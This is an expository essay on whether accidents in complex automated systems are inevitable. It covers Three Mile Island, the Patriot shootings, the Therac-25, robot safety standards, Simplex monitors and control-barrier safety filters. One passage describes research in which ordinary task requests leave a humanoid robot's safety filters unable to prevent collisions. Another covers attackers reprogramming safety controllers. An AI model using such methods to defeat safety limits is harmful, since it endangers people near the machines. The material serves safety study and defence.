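Perrow's main case is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* and Scharre, who follows Perrow's book, describe the sequence of events.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to carry heat away from the reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core went on producing heat.
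2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve on their pipe closed. A repair tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators.
3. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as its designers intended. It should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed.
4. Cooling water escaped through the open valve as steam. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was high. Worried that this tank would fill completely, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted.

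The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open. Perrow counts four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device, and believes the operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. They followed their training, which made the accident worse.

The accident destroyed the reactor but released little radiation. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC knows of no detectable effects on health.

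The official inquiry also used the word "inevitable", but for different reasons. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, where more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had studied a similar incident, in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, and urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not.

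This warning is a problem for Perrow, because people at the supplier already knew about the operators' decisive mistake. The Commission thought an accident was inevitable as long as the plant's owner, its suppliers and its regulator left known faults uncorrected. Perrow thinks one would eventually have happened even if they had tried much harder. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins questions whether Perrow's leading example fits the theory at all. He also objects, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents.

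### Safeguards that cause accidents

Perrow argues that safety devices can create new kinds of accident. Each device is another part that can fail, mislead an operator or interact with the rest of the system. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Backups can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, had a main rubber seal and a backup at each joint in its booster rockets. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that when the main seal failed, it led the backup to fail too. Managers had agreed to launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup.

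Whether a safety device does more good than harm depends on how many injuries it prevents and how many it causes. Suppose a warehouse carrier injures someone once in 1,000 years of operation, and a new emergency brake would prevent nine out of ten of these injuries. But once in 500 years, the brake would trigger by mistake and throw the carrier's load onto someone. With the brake, the carrier would cause 2.1 injuries per 1,000 years, 0.1 of the original kind and 2 from the brake, which is about twice as many as before. If the brake threw a load onto someone only once in 50,000 years, the total would be 0.12, and the brake would be well worth having.

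Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits, but disagree that making a system safer always makes it more complex. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove functions that nobody needs, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. These measures often cost less than backups and leave fewer parts to interact. For a robot, the equivalent would be a lighter arm or a weaker motor.

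### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other American researchers began to study organisations that handled serious hazards with very few accidents. They called these *high reliability organisations*. Their main examples were US Navy aircraft carriers and American air traffic control.

These researchers attribute the good records to habits and training. Members of such organisations treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, practise recovering from surprises and let the person with the most expertise decide. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, despite the strict chain of command, and at least three people share control over how the cables that stop a landing aircraft are set. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma is that an organisation can run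 centrally most of the time and hand authority to people on the spot when something goes wrong.

Leveson and colleagues find several weaknesses in this work. Its researchers chose organisations because they had good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. Organisations with bad records might have the same habits, so the method cannot show that the habits prevent accidents.

The carriers and control centres also had advantages that most organisations lack. Their technology changed slowly, and their staff knew almost everything about it. The researchers also visited the carriers in peacetime, when a captain lost little by postponing flights in bad weather. A company that changes its robots' software every month to keep up with competitors has neither stable technology nor much freedom to wait.

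Even the sailor's authority to stop a landing works only because the sailor can make just one decision, which puts the aircraft into a safe state, and because there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

#### Submarines before and after 1963

The clearest success in this literature is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to stop submarines from flooding. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers only the watertight hull and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that, in the programme's first 45 years, no submarine sank because its hull lost integrity.

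By the Navy's count, 16 of its submarines sank from causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 45 years it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have expected to lose 15, and the chance of losing at most one would have been about 1 in 200,000. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it can't all be credited to SUBSAFE, because many of the submarines lost earlier were much cruder.

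The programme's narrow aim made its task easier. A flooded submarine is deadly to its crew and useless to the Navy, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission. The Navy also has no competitors to put it out of business. Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations could copy the programme unchanged. But a robot maker could adopt a similarly narrow focus by applying the strictest discipline to the brakes and the speed limiter, instead of trying to cover millions of lines of code less thoroughly.

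#### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. These were a good test of the high reliability account, since few organisations have stronger reasons to avoid an accident. According to Perrow, who was not a neutral judge, Sagan explained each event using both theories and found the high reliability account inadequate. Training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and safety came second to the interests of particular groups and to pressure to get work done.

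In one false alarm in 1979, data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate against the Soviet Union.

Yet when Leveson and colleagues wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. They note that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of extraordinary luck or of strong defences. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many safeguards remained in each near miss and how likely each was to prevent a detonation.

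### The Patriot shootings

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to robots in a chapter on the inevitability of failure in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The main military example is the Patriot, a largely automated US Army system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, shot down in late March. The Patriot's computer misidentified it as a missile that homes in on radars. A radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have corrected the mistake but did not work. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the computer and approved the shot. Three safeguards failed together, as the three in the earlier example could from a single cause. Here the failures were partly linked, because the crew had little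 to go on except what the computer displayed.

After this the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. It was still set to fire automatically, so this amounted to ordering it to fire. The missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and investigators never established why.

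How bad this record looks depends on the denominator. Scharre counts two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. In the third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot whose radar had locked on to the plane. But friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 missions. A Defense Department panel noted that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, which makes the rate one in a million or lower.

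Human control limited the shootings, though it did not prevent them. Operators could stop using a battery once they knew what it had done, whereas Scharre fears that a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. The computer could have repeated its mistake about the Tornado whenever similar conditions arose.

### An explanation from years earlier

Scharre presents both shootings as normal accidents, but Ding thinks this fits the F/A-18 much better than the Tornado. Few people could have foreseen the false missile track that led to the F/A-18 shooting. The Tornado was shot down because of known problems that the Army had not fixed. Training exercises had revealed the poor identification system, and operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for missiles.

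Ding argues that Perrow and the high reliability school both start their analysis too late, once a system is already in use. The US military usually buys software by the *waterfall* method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. As a result, displays confuse users, developers never learn how people will use the system, and known faults remain because nobody wants to rework the design.

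In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

Ding tests the argument on four cases, including the 2003 Patriot incidents. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly indicated that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display gave the plane's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive readings in their heads. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project who had served in combat, had argued fiercely for the display to show the direction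 too.

A rival explanation, closer to Perrow's, is that the computer may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy plane that was landing, so crew members who asked about the airliner received data on the wrong aircraft. Ding answers that good designers would have foreseen this too and made the computer alert the crew to the change.

In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew, using a new touch-screen system, had become confused about which station controlled the propellers. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in control design when it modernised the system. When it later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The high reliability school would emphasise that the sailors were also exhausted and badly trained.

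The fourth case is a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force planned flights for more than 120,000 people with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The unit worked closely with users and changed its programs often. When the number of flights overloaded the planning tool, Kessel Run fixed it within 12 hours.

These cases make it plausible that bad procurement causes accidents, but they cannot show how many it causes. Three of the four are accidents that Ding chose because they had happened, much as the high reliability researchers chose organisations with good records. The waterfall method was standard, so it presumably also produced many systems that never had a serious accident. The fourth case, a success, lasted 17 days and involved a scheduling tool, not a weapon. Ding accepts that constant updating may be wrong for systems such as nuclear command.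 Frequent changes to robots let developers act on what users tell them, but also weaken the evidence from earlier testing.

### Could the theory be wrong?

Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's grid is a poor predictor of which industries have the most accidents. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell, yet they crash very rarely. Mining is much lower on the grid but has always been deadly.

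Leveson and colleagues also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that his placements may be circular. If air traffic control had few accidents, he may have inferred that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for evidence of this. If so, the grid cannot explain the accident records, because it was partly based on them.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Perrow's theory, which concerns system accidents. Most deaths in mines come from component failures, which the theory does not claim to predict. But this defence makes the theory harder to refute. A supporter can say that a complex, tightly coupled system that has run for decades without a disaster will still have one, and can classify a disaster in a simple system as a component failure.

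A comparative version of the theory is easier to test. Researchers could measure the complexity and coupling of similar plants from their designs, before looking at their accidents, and then check whether the more complex and tightly coupled plants have more accidents per year of operation. Perrow reports that work of this kind on the petroleum industry, by Frederick Wolf and E. Berniker, supports the theory. Such a result can show that complexity raises the risk of an accident, but not that an accident is inevitable.

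Calling accidents "inevitable" also does not specify how often they will happen, and Scharre accepts that designers often cannot predict the rate accurately. A regulator deciding whether to allow a robot in a hospital needs to know whether to expect one accident a year or one in a million years.

Perrow himself argues that catastrophes should be much rarer than accidents. A leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a crowd of people nearby and no warning.

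On the other hand, a robot's makers can't simply rely on a low failure rate that they calculated themselves. If the dangerous combinations are the ones nobody has thought of, the makers will have left them out of the calculation too. Reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average time between failures of 10,000 years.

Such calculations usually count failures of parts, but an accident can happen without any part failing. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though its legs, software and engines all worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

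Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who also investigated the fatal overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, concludes that engineers should write down the conditions that must always hold, such as that a robot's motors have no power while someone is inside its cage. They should then look for every command, delay or mistaken assumption that could break each condition. The operators at Three Mile Island and the lander's software both acted on mistaken assumptions about the state of the machine they controlled. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this tradition.

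### Loosening the coupling

If designers decide how complex and tightly coupled a system is, Perrow's theory implies that accidents are inevitable only for some designs. Leveson and colleagues consider this the main flaw in his pessimism. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors, restricting what passes between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

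Perrow largely agrees that this can be done. Air traffic control used to be more tightly coupled, and jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. Perrow also found the start of 2000 reassuring. Many computers mishandled the date and failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

Software in financial markets acts faster than people can. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Regulators responded with *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 halts occurred on one day in August 2015. The halts give people time to intervene, though they do not prevent sudden falls. Scharre points out that nobody can call such a halt in a war.

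The slack in loosely coupled systems often makes them less efficient. A line of warehouse carriers, each a metre long, might move at 2 metres per second with gaps of a metre. If one stops dead, the carrier behind has half a second before it hits. At half a metre per second with gaps of 4 metres, it has eight seconds, long enough for a slow program to recover or for a person to press a button. But one carrier then passes every ten seconds instead of every second, so a company under pressure to deliver will be tempted to close the gaps.

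Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power stations or aircraft. Users often cannot tell how such a system reaches a decision, and it acts too quickly for a supervisor to step in. People may also fail to recognise near misses, and so not learn from them. Maas bases this argument on the features of these systems, not on accident rates, and considers the danger smaller where a slow human organisation has to act on a program's decision, or where everyone involved wants the system to be safe. Maas suggests limiting the speed and autonomy of AI systems outside their intended surroundings, and using several different designs so that one fault cannot disable them all.

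A lone robot vacuum cleaner belongs near the bottom of Perrow's grid, even if its software is complicated. It can stop anywhere, nothing else depends on it, and its motor is too weak to do much harm. A welding arm that repeats one fast movement is tightly coupled but linear, and a fence removes most of the danger. A group of armed drones that exchange targets and fire without approval belongs in the top right corner. An enemy would also be looking for a combination of events that nobody has tested. These placements are rough judgements, open to the same objection as Perrow's own.

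Joining a fleet can move a robot towards that corner without changing its body. Vacuum cleaners that share an online service are still too weak to hurt many people, but driverless taxis with the same kind of connection have far more energy and could do more harm.

A shared flaw can disable a whole group even without such a service. Scharre describes how the computers on eight F-22 fighters all shut down as the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment across the Pacific.

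## From 1985: limits that hold when the main software fails

A flaw shared by every robot in a fleet does far less harm if something other than the faulty software keeps each robot within safe limits. Engineers often illustrate this with a medical machine whose makers had removed such limits.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11, according to lecture slides by Feitelson, a computer scientist. In one mode, the machine fired a weak electron beam directly at the patient, using magnets to spread it. In the other, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays and absorbed most of their energy. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

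Earlier Therac machines had independent protective circuits and mechanical *interlocks*, devices that block a dangerous action unless some condition holds, such as the target being in position. The Therac-25 relied more on software and did not duplicate all the old protections, btw.media explains. In its safety analysis, the maker put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

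*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) identified six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. According to Create Digital, a patient in Georgia received 20,000 rad, when a typical session delivers about 200. It reports four deaths, while other accounts report three. The surviving records do not show that the overdose alone caused every later death.

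Investigators traced the later accidents to two flaws. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry. If the correction came within about eight seconds, while the magnets were still adjusting, part of the software missed it. The screen then showed one treatment while the machine was set up for another. In Yakima, Washington, the software skipped its check of the equipment's position whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. Nobody has established how the software caused the first three accidents. After one of them, in Hamilton, Ontario, the maker thought it had found the cause and modified its machines. A modified machine injured a patient in Yakima three months later, as Leveson and Turner describe.

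An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error as the machine in Tyler. Students at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago kept triggering it with their unusual typing, but this only blew fuses, because the Therac-20 still had its hardware interlocks. *The Therac-25 Incidents* concludes, "There will always be another software bug." It recommends treating software like any other part whose failure could be catastrophic, and never letting safety depend on it alone.

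Leveson and Turner say that coding errors like these two are unusual, and that most accidents involving computers come from mistaken or missing requirements. A hardware interlock helps in both cases because it responds to the target's position, regardless of why the software fired. But it blocks only the dangers its designer thought of, and it has to remain separate from the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

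### Fences, switches and stop buttons

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) starts its history of factory robot safety rules on 25 January 1979, at a Ford plant in Michigan where robots fetched parts from shelves. The inventory system was not working properly, so a worker, Robert Williams, climbed into the racks to get parts by hand, and a robot arm struck and killed him.

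The usual remedy is a fence with a switch on its gate. The motors draw their power through two *contactors*, heavy-duty electrical switches, and opening the gate opens both and cuts the power. Either one is enough to stop the robot. Springs hold the contactors open unless a signal closes them, so a broken wire has the same effect as an open gate. An attacker who controls the robot's software can send the arm anywhere inside the fence, but can't restore power while the gate is open. An emergency stop button can use the same contactors, but safety standards treat it as an extra because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

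*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Caiwu Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a reference design from Siemens, the authors' employer, in which the whole chain from button to contactors has a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing the complete chain, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, so engineers calculate it from data on each part, such as how many operations a contactor survives. One of the two standard methods also assumes that 10 per cent of failures disable both contactors at once, so it does not rely on the independence that Knight and Leveson found missing in software.

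Where a fence would be in the way, engineers can guard an opening with a *light curtain*, a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts them. The curtain has to be far enough from the robot that a person who walks through it cannot reach the robot before it stops. The standard ISO 13855 sets the minimum distance as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*K* is a person's approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking. *T* is the time from the interruption to a complete stop, and *C* allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, *C* is 128 millimetres. If an arm stops within 0.3 seconds, the curtain must stand about 0.6 metres away.

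### Force, speed and distance

Some jobs need a person and a robot in the same space. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, describe four ways to allow this. ISO revised the standard in 2025, and the anonymous website Humanoid Liability reports that the revision absorbed the specification.

In the simplest method, the robot stands still under a monitored stop until the person leaves. In hand guiding, the person moves the arm directly. The other two methods let the robot work while someone is nearby, and they limit different things.

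*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before contact. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so they need at least 0.89 metres between them, plus a margin for sensor errors. If the arm moves at a quarter of the speed and brakes in 0.1 seconds, the minimum falls to 0.36 metres. The distance sensors have to detect the person reliably.

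*Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact mild. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on experiments with 100 volunteers, who reported when increasing pressure began to hurt. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a steady push and 280 for a brief impact. For the face, it is 65 newtons. Pressure has separate limits because the same force hurts more through a narrow edge.

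Expressing the limits as energy makes them easier to compare with a robot's movement. The specification treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre. Compressing it until the force reaches *F* takes *F*²/(2*k*) of energy, so the 280-newton limit for brief contact is equivalent to about 1.6 joules.

Suppose the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms and travels at 0.25 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 5 × 0.25², or about 0.16 joules, a tenth of the limit. Even if the chest absorbed all of it, the force would peak at about 90 newtons. The calculation assumes blunt contact, a person who is free to move back, and motors that stop pushing on impact, so it would not apply if the arm carried a knife or pinned someone against a wall. At 1 metre per second, the same arm would have 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, which is above the limit.

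### When stopping means falling

Cutting the power makes a typical factory arm safe because brakes lock its joints and hold it in place without electricity or software. But a humanoid that loses power while walking falls over.

Suppose the humanoid has a mass of 35 kilograms, its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, and nothing slows the fall. It releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.7, or about 240 joules, some 1,500 times the energy of the slow arm. Only part of this would reach a person standing next to it, but 1 per cent would exceed the limit for the chest. Weaker motors wouldn't reduce the energy, because it comes from gravity. A lighter or shorter robot would release less, and so would one that crouched first. If crouching left the centre of mass only 0.2 metres to fall, the energy would be about 69 joules.

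Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, to find out how much of the usual safety equipment still works. A light curtain guarded the open side and signaled a certified safety controller, which sent a stop command by radio. These steps met existing standards, but the last one did not, because it relied on the robot's own balancing software to stop the robot and then hold it upright. That software runs on an ordinary computer, and nobody has established how often it fails.

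Stopping too abruptly can also topple the robot. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. The G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, which brought the worst-case response of the whole system to about 1.1 seconds. With the 30-millimetre curtain from the earlier example, the minimum distance would be 1.9 metres, but the cell measured only 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot might also be walking towards the person.

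When Ding and colleagues cut the radio link, the robot came to a balanced stop in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that fell in 22 per cent of such stops would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 12 without a fall.

Older standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around factories. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the rules for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots, those for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around, and those for personal care robots do not cover factories. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. ISO's draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so switching them off can itself be dangerous. McKinsey's *Humanoid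 robots* expects the finished standard to include requirements for reducing harm from falls, predictable behaviour and gentle contact.

The draft will not specify how a robot should stop safely, because the committee wants to define the outcome and leave the method to makers, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft under review, with an ISO-wide vote and final approval still to come. The three-year timetable Novanta gives began in July 2025, which would put publication in 2028. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO has a separate text in its final stages for robots in public places and homes, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

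China is moving faster. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, written for the news agency Xinhua, that on 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards for humanoids, including their mechanical and electrical safety. The standards are still at the planning stage.

### A simple controller behind a clever one

A robot that cannot simply switch off needs software to keep it safe, but this doesn't have to be the software that does the robot's job. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers use a capable controller without trusting it. It adds a much simpler controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a monitor that chooses between the two. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a similar design, with a sophisticated main flight controller and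 a backup based on the older 747's.

The monitor uses a set of *recoverable states*, those from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. The system repeats the same steps many times a second.

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the sensors and calculates where the robot could be at the next check if it obeyed.
3. If every such state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
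4. Otherwise the monitor ignores the command and hands control to the simple controller.
5. The capable controller gets control back only when the robot is well inside the recoverable states again.

For example, suppose a warehouse carrier is approaching a wall at 2 metres per second. Its simple controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the capable controller can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case, the carrier travels another 0.205 metres before the next check and reaches 2.1 metres per second. It then needs 2.1²/(2 × 2), or about 1.10 metres, to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller when the wall is about 1.31 metres away.

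The proof of safety is short. The carrier starts in a recoverable state. At each check, either the next state will also be recoverable, or the simple controller takes over while the current state still is. The carrier therefore never hits the wall. As with the speed limiter described earlier, nobody has to predict what the main software will do. The two controllers also don't have to fail independently, because the proof relies only on the simple one.

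It relies on the simple controller's brakes. On a wet floor the carrier might slow at only 1 metre per second squared, and it would hit the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. The monitor also needs correct information about distance and speed, and must run where the capable controller can't interfere with it.

A carrier's recoverable states can be calculated from two numbers with a one-line formula, but a humanoid's depend on the position and speed of dozens of joints, which foot is on the ground and everything nearby. Researchers have begun to train neural networks to estimate whether a humanoid can still stop safely. Ding and colleagues object that an assessor could not certify such an estimate, because it provides statistical confidence rather than a guarantee.

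### How a safety filter works

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or takes control away. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, describe the common form as an optimisation problem that the robot solves again at every control step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_ref‖² over all *u* in *U*, subject to d*φ*/d*t* ≤ −*D*.

Here *u*_ref is the command from the main controller, and *u* is the command the filter sends to the motors. *U* is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The *safety index* *φ* measures danger, and a value above zero means the robot is breaking its safety rule, for example by being too close to an obstacle. *D* is the rate at which the index must fall. The filter considers only commands that reduce the danger fast enough and picks the one closest to the main controller's command.

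One popular type, the *control barrier function*, sets *D* to *λφ*, where *λ* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. While the robot is safe, *φ* is negative, so the rule allows the danger to grow, but more and more slowly as the limit approaches. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 metres from a person and can change its speed instantly. With *d* as the distance, *φ* is 0.5 − *d*, and the rule reduces to

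approach speed ≤ *λ*(*d* − 0.5).

If *λ* is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away, at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and not at all from 0.5 metres. If the planner always requests 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves at that speed at first, then slows down smoothly and never comes closer than 0.5 metres, provided that the person stands still.

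The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, its sensors are right, and its motors respond as the equations predict. The engineer's settings must also ensure that satisfying the rule on *φ* prevents a collision. Finally, at every step *U* must contain at least one command that satisfies the rule; otherwise the problem has no solution.

### Seven filters, all defeated

Bao and colleagues found that the last two conditions can fail without any break-in. They tested seven filters, at least three of which team member Changliu Liu had helped develop. The attacker could only give the robot ordinary tasks, as any user might. The attacker added a task that was safe on its own but left the robot in a posture or motion that made its original task, normally also safe, go wrong.

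In simulation, they found at least one such case for every filter. They then recreated one case per filter on a real Unitree G1, moving only its upper body near a fixed obstacle, and the failure occurred again each time. They counted cases in which the robot got stuck as failures, as well as collisions.

The settings can fail because a real arm has momentum. To allow for this, many filters use an index that combines distance with speed, but this index can improve while the arm is still getting closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person steps into view when the arm is 0.5 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second. Let *v* be the rate at which the distance grows, which starts at −1, and let *a* be the arm's acceleration away from the person. The main controller keeps requesting the approach, while the filter requires *v* + *a* to be at least *D*, with *a* multiplied by one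 second.

With *D* at 0.1, the arm hits the person after about 0.74 seconds, at more than 0.4 metres per second, even though the filter satisfies its rule at every instant. With *D* at 1, the arm would turn back before reaching the person, but it would have to start by slowing at 2 metres per second squared. If its motors can manage only 1.5, no command satisfies the rule. Only values of *D* between about 0.4 and 0.5 both avoid the collision and stay within the motors' limits. This range would shift or disappear if the person appeared at a different distance or the arm were moving faster.

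Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied this setting in one of their cases. As they raised the required rate, the attack stopped working and then started working again. At the higher values, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle switched from the wrist to the elbow, which the motors could not move away fast enough. Bao and colleagues know of no general method for choosing settings that work for every task and room.

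A deeper weakness is that these filters look only one step ahead. A command may be the safest available now and still lead to a state with no safe move. A Simplex monitor avoids this if its set of recoverable states is correct, but that set is hard to work out for a humanoid. Bao and colleagues regard it as an open research problem to build filters that look ahead and guarantee there will always be a safe move. In the meantime, they suggest that robots refuse to insert new tasks into a schedule already under way.

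How worrying this is depends on how common such situations are, which nobody knows. In another experiment, Bao and colleagues picked scenarios they already knew were vulnerable and tried 125 requests in each. Their guided search produced 3,277 failures and random requests produced 1,760, a ratio of 1.86, although their abstract gives it as three. The results table lists 40 scenarios, but the text describes 35. If 40 is correct, about 35 per cent of random requests caused a failure. In rooms like these, a patient could therefore cause a failure by accident, for example by asking for a glass of water at the wrong moment.

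However, the attacker in this work knows the filter, its settings, the layout of the room and the robot's task. The experiments also did not include the cameras and mapping software of a complete robot. No humanoid on sale yet had any of these filters as a standard feature. A filter's failure matters less if another limit keeps the collision mild. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second carries only 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, even if its filter has failed.

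### Who can change the limit?

The first test of a safeguard against attackers is whether someone who controls the robot's main computer can change it. A maximum speed stored as a setting on that computer is not an independent limit, however low it is. After 2010, researchers hacked robots designed to work beside people and changed their safety settings.

| Limit | Can control of the main computer change it? | What else can defeat it |
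|---|---|---|
| Motor too weak to injure | No | Gravity, or a sharp tool |
| Gate switch wired to contactors | No | Staff who bypass the switch |
| Speed limit on a separate safety controller | Only if a connection allows reprogramming | An intruder who reaches it another way |
| Safety filter on the main computer | Yes | Wrong settings, or a state with no safe move |
| Radio stop command to a walking robot | Yes, because the robot's own software must obey it | A fall |

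The light curtain and safety controller in the Siemens cell pass this test, but the last link does not, because someone in control of the G1's computer could make it ignore the stop command. Makers can run a safety filter or a Simplex monitor on a separate processor, or keep it apart from the other programs with an operating system kernel whose isolation has been proved.

A separate processor is not enough if attackers can reach it. In 2017 intruders attacked a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malware that researchers named Triton. The plant had safety controllers, separate from the computers that ran normal operations, to shut down equipment if pressures or temperatures became dangerous. The intruders got through the plant's network to a workstation that engineers used to program these controllers, and installed their own code from there. Each controller had a physical key switch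 that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

Some of the controllers then detected an error and shut down part of the plant, which led to the discovery of the malware. Nobody was hurt. Investigators suspected that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. People who think failure is inevitable can point out that the attackers reached the equipment that was supposed to protect the plant. Those who disagree can reply that the controllers went into their safe state when something was wrong, and that turning a key would have blocked the change. The same response might not protect a robot, because a shutdown is safe for a chemical plant's valves but not for a machine in mid-stride.

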